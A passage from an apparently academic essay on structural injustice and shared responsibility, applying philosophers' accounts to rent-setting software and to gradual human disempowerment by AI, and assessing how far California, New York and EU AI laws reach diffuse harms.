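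Browne is right that a public body should not have to wait for proof of fault. But whether a harm can be traced is a poor test of whether it is structural. In the staff-replacement example, each organisation's share of the damage is known exactly, so Browne's definition would seem to make it a case for liability. The organisations would still need a common rule, because finding one of them at fault would leave the other nine with the same incentives.

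### McKeown on those with power

McKeown (2024), in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, puts more weight on who could change the situation. She argues that structures make some choices expensive without forcing anyone to act in a particular way, and that powerful agents have more room to choose than others. She divides structural injustice into three kinds:

- It is pure if it is unintended and unforeseeable, and no agent has the capacity to remedy it.
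- It is avoidable if it is foreseeable and some agents have the capacity to remedy it but fail to.
- It is deliberate if powerful agents could remedy it but intentionally keep it going because they benefit.

Young treated housing and sweatshops as cases where most participants are not to blame. McKeown disagrees. She considers sweatshops a deliberate injustice, because large clothing companies lobby governments and set weak standards for themselves. She considers a housing shortage like the one Sandy faces avoidable, because landlords and governments know about it and could do more.

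McKeown supports this with the sociologist Matthew Desmond's study of evictions in Milwaukee. In American housing courts, 90 percent of landlords have lawyers, compared with 10 percent of tenants. A programme in the South Bronx gave families legal aid from 2005 to 2008 and prevented eviction in 86 percent of cases. Desmond also proposed housing vouchers for all low-income families. She concludes that powerful agents who fail to use such remedies bear moral responsibility and can deserve blame, unlike ordinary participants in Young's model.

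This is a clear improvement on Young's treatment of companies and governments. But McKeown's categories leave out injustices that people have foreseen but no existing agent can remedy. Such an injustice is too foreseeable to count as pure, and it doesn't count as avoidable either, because nobody could have avoided it. Climate change, her own candidate for a pure injustice, fits neither category, since scientists have long warned about it and she suggests that ending it may require a new economic system and new institutions. The same may be true of gradual disempowerment, since many people have read the warning but no company or state clearly has the power to prevent it.

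She could drop "unforeseeable" from her definition of pure injustice. The definition would then cover such cases, but the people who had read the warnings would need to know what to do about them.

### Collins on forming a body that can act

The philosopher Stephanie Collins (2019) offers an answer that starts from how groups are organised. *The Tripartite Model*, the opening chapter of her book on group duties, distinguishes three kinds of group. A collective, such as the United Kingdom, has a procedure for making decisions and gives its members roles in carrying them out. A coalition, such as conservatives in Britain and the United States taken together, has shared goals but no such procedure. Any other set of agents is a combination, such as the states that make up "the international community".

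On Collins's view, the only groups that can have duties of their own are collectives, which can make decisions. In 2012 the head of the United Nations said that the international community had a responsibility to stop the bloodshed in Syria. Collins thinks this cannot be literally true, because the international community could not decide anything. The charitable reading is that each state had a duty to act in response to the others with the aim of bringing peace, which Collins calls a coordination duty. According to a review of her book, *Group Duties*, this duty applies when no other group is better able to help, and its aim can be to produce the outcome or to form a collective that could.

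Her view fits well with Pettit's claim that groups are agents only if they are organised. Humanity is not organised, so it cannot have a duty to prevent its own disempowerment, but companies, states and citizens can each have a duty to help create a body that could prevent it.

Among the ten organisations, this might require only seven at first, because an agreement among seven would already leave its members better off than no agreement. A director could promise to keep her staff if at least six others make the same promise. If they refuse, she loses nothing by having offered. Such a deal between competitors might break the same antitrust law that the government used against RealPage, so it would be safer for her to support a law that binds them all.

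Collins explains what people should do but says less about why participants in an injustice, in particular, should do it. Kahn (2018), in *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics*, applies an earlier version of the idea to structural injustice and argues that people who are likely to help reproduce an injustice in future should take reasonable precautions now. It may be unfair to blame a shopper for contributing to sweatshop labour if she could not reasonably avoid doing so, but others can blame her if she made no effort to help form a body capable of ending such labour. This answers Nussbaum's objection that on Young's view nobody can ever be guilty of failing to act.

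A new collective body can also misuse its power. A landlords' association can fix rents, and a world regulator strong enough to stop companies from automating could dominate citizens. People who help to create such a body therefore also have some responsibility to consider how others will control it.

### What each party owes in two cases

The table applies these proposals to rent-setting software and to gradual disempowerment. The rent columns are based on the plaintiffs' allegation that coordination raised rents. "Enforce" means having the power to compel or penalise someone, not just the right to criticise them.

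| Position | Rent-setting software: what they owe | Who can enforce it | Gradual disempowerment: what they owe | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor or developer | Remove rules and uses of data that raise rents above the competitive level, and let outsiders test the results | Courts, with a monitor to check compliance | Study how far customers replace human decisions, publish the results and support limits that bind competitors too | Legislatures, if they pass suitable laws |
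| Buyer | Set rents independently and stop using software that coordinates them | Courts, when renters or attorneys general sue | Keep enough trained people to take important decisions back, and offer to join a common limit on replacement | Unions where they are strong, and legislatures |
| Investor | Ask how the company earns its returns, and vote against collusive pricing | Other shareholders, to a limited extent | Stop rewarding companies for blocking common limits | Almost nobody at present |
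| Regulator or legislature | Test for coordination, restrict software that causes it and deal with the housing shortage | Courts for legal duties, and voters | Measure human influence, prepare taxes or limits early and negotiate with other countries | Voters, while governments still depend on them |
| Ordinary user | A leasing agent should question recommendations that look wrong and report suspected collusion | Her employer, who may prefer her to accept them | Someone who uses AI at work or at home should support common limits and avoid handing over decisions she could not take back | Nobody |
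| Person harmed | A tenant may share her records or join a campaign if it is safe | Nobody | A jobseeker may do the same, with help from an organisation | Nobody |

The two cases differ mainly in who can enforce the duties. Lawyers could name RealPage and its clients, estimate what renters had lost and ask a court to change how the software worked. Nobody can yet do this for a general loss of influence. Workers and voters are the people most likely to enforce duties in that case, but they would lose the power to do so if the process went far enough. That is a good reason to turn the most important duties into law early.

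McKeown's categories also show which disputed facts about RealPage matter morally. If its managers wrote the guardrails to keep rents above the competitive level, the injustice was deliberate. If an honest mistake about demand made the recommendations too high, the injustice became avoidable once the company could reasonably have discovered the mistake. The settlements did not establish which explanation is correct.

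### Four objections to shared responsibility

Lin and Chen admit that telling nearly everyone to help may seem vague. For medical AI, they respond with recommendations for each stage of development. Before choosing a problem, for example, developers should involve marginalised groups and check whether the project would widen the gap in resources between patients. When choosing data, they should check that it represents the relevant groups. This advice is useful to developers but offers little guidance to voters. Vagueness is also more harmful in a company's duties than in an individual's, because a company can hold a workshop and announce that it has met its responsibility. A duty to coordinate is easier to check, because others can find out whether a company answered a proposal for a common limit, what conditions it set and whether it lobbied against the result.

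Someone might also accept each duty in the table and be unable to meet them all. According to *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group*, the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan answers a similar worry by saying that people need only concentrate on the background institutions of their own society. That makes the task manageable, but it would let a British user of AI ignore a data worker in East Africa whose labour she depends on. Browne's imperfect responsibility accommodates such links better, but if everyone chooses freely, popular causes may attract plenty of help while others get none. Apel's duty to see that somebody takes on each task could correct this, and public bodies and campaign groups are better placed to do that than individuals. The difficulty of meeting every duty does not excuse a large company that already employs people to follow policy and speak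 to legislators.

Asking victims to help can also make their situation worse. McKeown notes that if Sandy campaigned for tenants' rights, she could become known as a difficult tenant and get poor references. She needs a home first, and she may have no time to campaign. Browne cites the political theorists Tamara Jugov and Lea Ypi, who warn against strict duties that victims could meet only through great sacrifice. Buddeberg still agrees with Young that victims share responsibility, and Muldoon, Graham and Cant go further, saying that if workers do not rebel, nobody else will.

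Workers may well be the people most likely to start a rebellion, but that does not mean they do wrong if they stay quiet. Whether it is fair to criticise them also depends on who is doing it. Other tenants might reasonably ask Sandy to sign a petition, but her landlord has no standing to criticise her for failing to resist him. McKeown uses the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's work to explain how others can make it less risky for victims to act. A union gives workers power to counter their employer's, and public housing gives tenants somewhere else to go. Those who can provide such protection should do so before they ask victims to take risks.

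The opposite worry is that powerful companies will describe their own part in an outcome as small because millions of people share responsibility for it. Young made this easier by saying that nobody can measure the shares. McKeown's account makes it much harder, but it allows the powerful a different excuse. A company can say that competition leaves it no capacity to act, and a government can say that other countries would ignore its rules.

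How companies respond to a proposed common rule is a fair test of the excuse that competition left them no choice. A company may honestly be unable to keep its staff while its rivals cut costs. But if it then lobbies against a law that would bind those rivals too, it can no longer blame competition. Public support for regulation is only limited evidence of good faith. Buddeberg suspects that some technology leaders who call for regulation are partly thinking of their profits. The details of the rule they support would be better evidence.

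### Once a harm has been publicly foreseen

Some philosophers think much of this apparatus becomes unnecessary once people know what is happening. Christian Barry and Kate Macdonald, whom Browne quotes, argue that a person can be liable for a harm she did not intend if she could reasonably have foreseen it and could have avoided acting harmfully without great sacrifice. On this view, a credible public warning removes the excuse of ignorance, and anyone who could prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice can then be blamed in the ordinary way.

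*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) supports part of this argument. It holds that people have a duty to guard against the harms their activities impose on others, and that this earlier duty determines what others can later hold them responsible for. A company that deploys an agent therefore can't defend itself merely by saying that nobody could have predicted the agent's exact action. Its responsibility depends on whether it took the precautions its role required. This would also narrow Matthias's responsibility gap in the case of the lift.

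The argument is harder to apply when no one can prevent the harm alone. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni adapted an example from Derek Parfit in which fifty million switches are connected to a torture machine. One switch makes no noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Each switch also controls the lights in someone's house, and everybody knows about the machine. The only way to have light without contributing to the torture is to organise and rewire the network. Sangiovanni concludes that people are at fault if they know they contribute to such a harm, have reasonable alternatives and remain indifferent. Browne replies that the wiring makes the example too simple, and that people going about ordinary life rarely have an alternative they can adopt alone.

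Both of them have a point. It would be harsh to blame a family for keeping its lights on, but fair to blame it for refusing to help with the rewiring. An electricity company that could rewire the network at modest cost would deserve much more blame if it didn't.

*Being implicated* gives a smaller example of the same kind. A beam traps a man after an earthquake, and three passers-by each hear him calling but walk on because the site is dirty and the weather unpleasant. Any two of them could have saved him. Each can still be blamed for ignoring him, although none could have rescued him alone. A company that ignores a proposal for joint action is in a similar position, provided it has good reason to think the danger is real.

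ProPublica's 2022 report gave landlords a reason to question RealPage's rent-setting software. Until then, a small landlord might have believed that the software only forecast demand, but afterwards he knew that experts suspected it of helping competitors coordinate. He could ask RealPage how it used other landlords' data, or go back to setting rents himself, probably without great hardship. If the software did coordinate rents, others can blame him for continuing to use it without asking questions. RealPage had less excuse from the start, because it knew how the software worked.

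Gradual disempowerment is different because the forecast is disputed. It would be unreasonable to blame people for not acting on every warning researchers publish, but uncertainty is a poor excuse for not investigating. Developers can already study how their customers use AI, and governments can measure how many important decisions people still make. Both can avoid steps that would be hard to reverse, such as letting whole professions stop training new people. It is fair to criticise them now for neglecting these precautions, though it is too early to blame them for a disaster that may not happen.

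Even if the forecast were certain, not every replacement would be blameworthy. If nine of the ten organisations had replaced their staff, the last would end up much worse off by keeping its own, and most people would consider that a great sacrifice. Making the conditional promise would be a much smaller sacrifice, so refusing to make it would be harder to excuse. Even replacing staff is harder to justify when an organisation shifts most of the damage onto the public, because it gains at the expense of people who never agreed to bear the loss.

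The argument from foresight can also discourage research. If studying its effects makes a company easier to blame, its lawyers may advise against it. Barry and Macdonald's standard partly deals with this, because it covers harms that a company could reasonably have foreseen as well as those it did. But outsiders can apply the standard only if they have enough information to show what the company would have found, which is one reason to require disclosure by law.

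### How far the AI laws reach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident". The incident must involve specified behaviour by a model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

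The words "single incident" exclude most of the harms that theorists of structural injustice have in mind. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies that coordinated pricing has a yearly cost above the law's $1 billion threshold, but that cost is spread in small monthly amounts over millions of flats. The law doesn't cover models like RealPage's software, and even if it did, RealPage would have had no catastrophic incident to report.

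New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on large developers' safety plans and on incidents. Developers will have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which should help the authorities respond when a model has escaped or assisted an attack. The shorter deadline does not help with harm that builds up over ten years. A developer could comply fully with both laws while its customers replaced most of their staff.

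The European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include reasonably foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". These could include a general loss of human influence. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules. But each provider is responsible only for the risks of its own models. If hundreds of systems each contributed a little to disempowerment, every provider might correctly find that its own model made little difference. Lazar's factory inspector makes the same mistake when he checks each of the manager's powers separately.

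The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many that employers use for hiring or that public authorities use to decide on benefits, but not software that recommends rents. The rules could help someone whom a particular system treats unfairly. But the rules for hiring software give no claim to people who cannot find work because employers as a whole need fewer people.

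Private lawsuits would not fill the gap. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but, as Buddeberg notes, withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to sue over damage that a particular AI system had caused. But a graduate whom no company hired would still have had to show which system was responsible and what job she would otherwise have got.

A law against diffuse harm would need information about the whole market. The regular evaluations that the Platform Work Directive requires of platforms come closer to providing it than the AI laws do. Governments could extend the idea by requiring large employers and AI providers to report each year which important decisions people still make, and by having a public body like the one Browne proposes combine the reports. That body could then recommend a limit or a tax without proving that any one company had caused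 the change.
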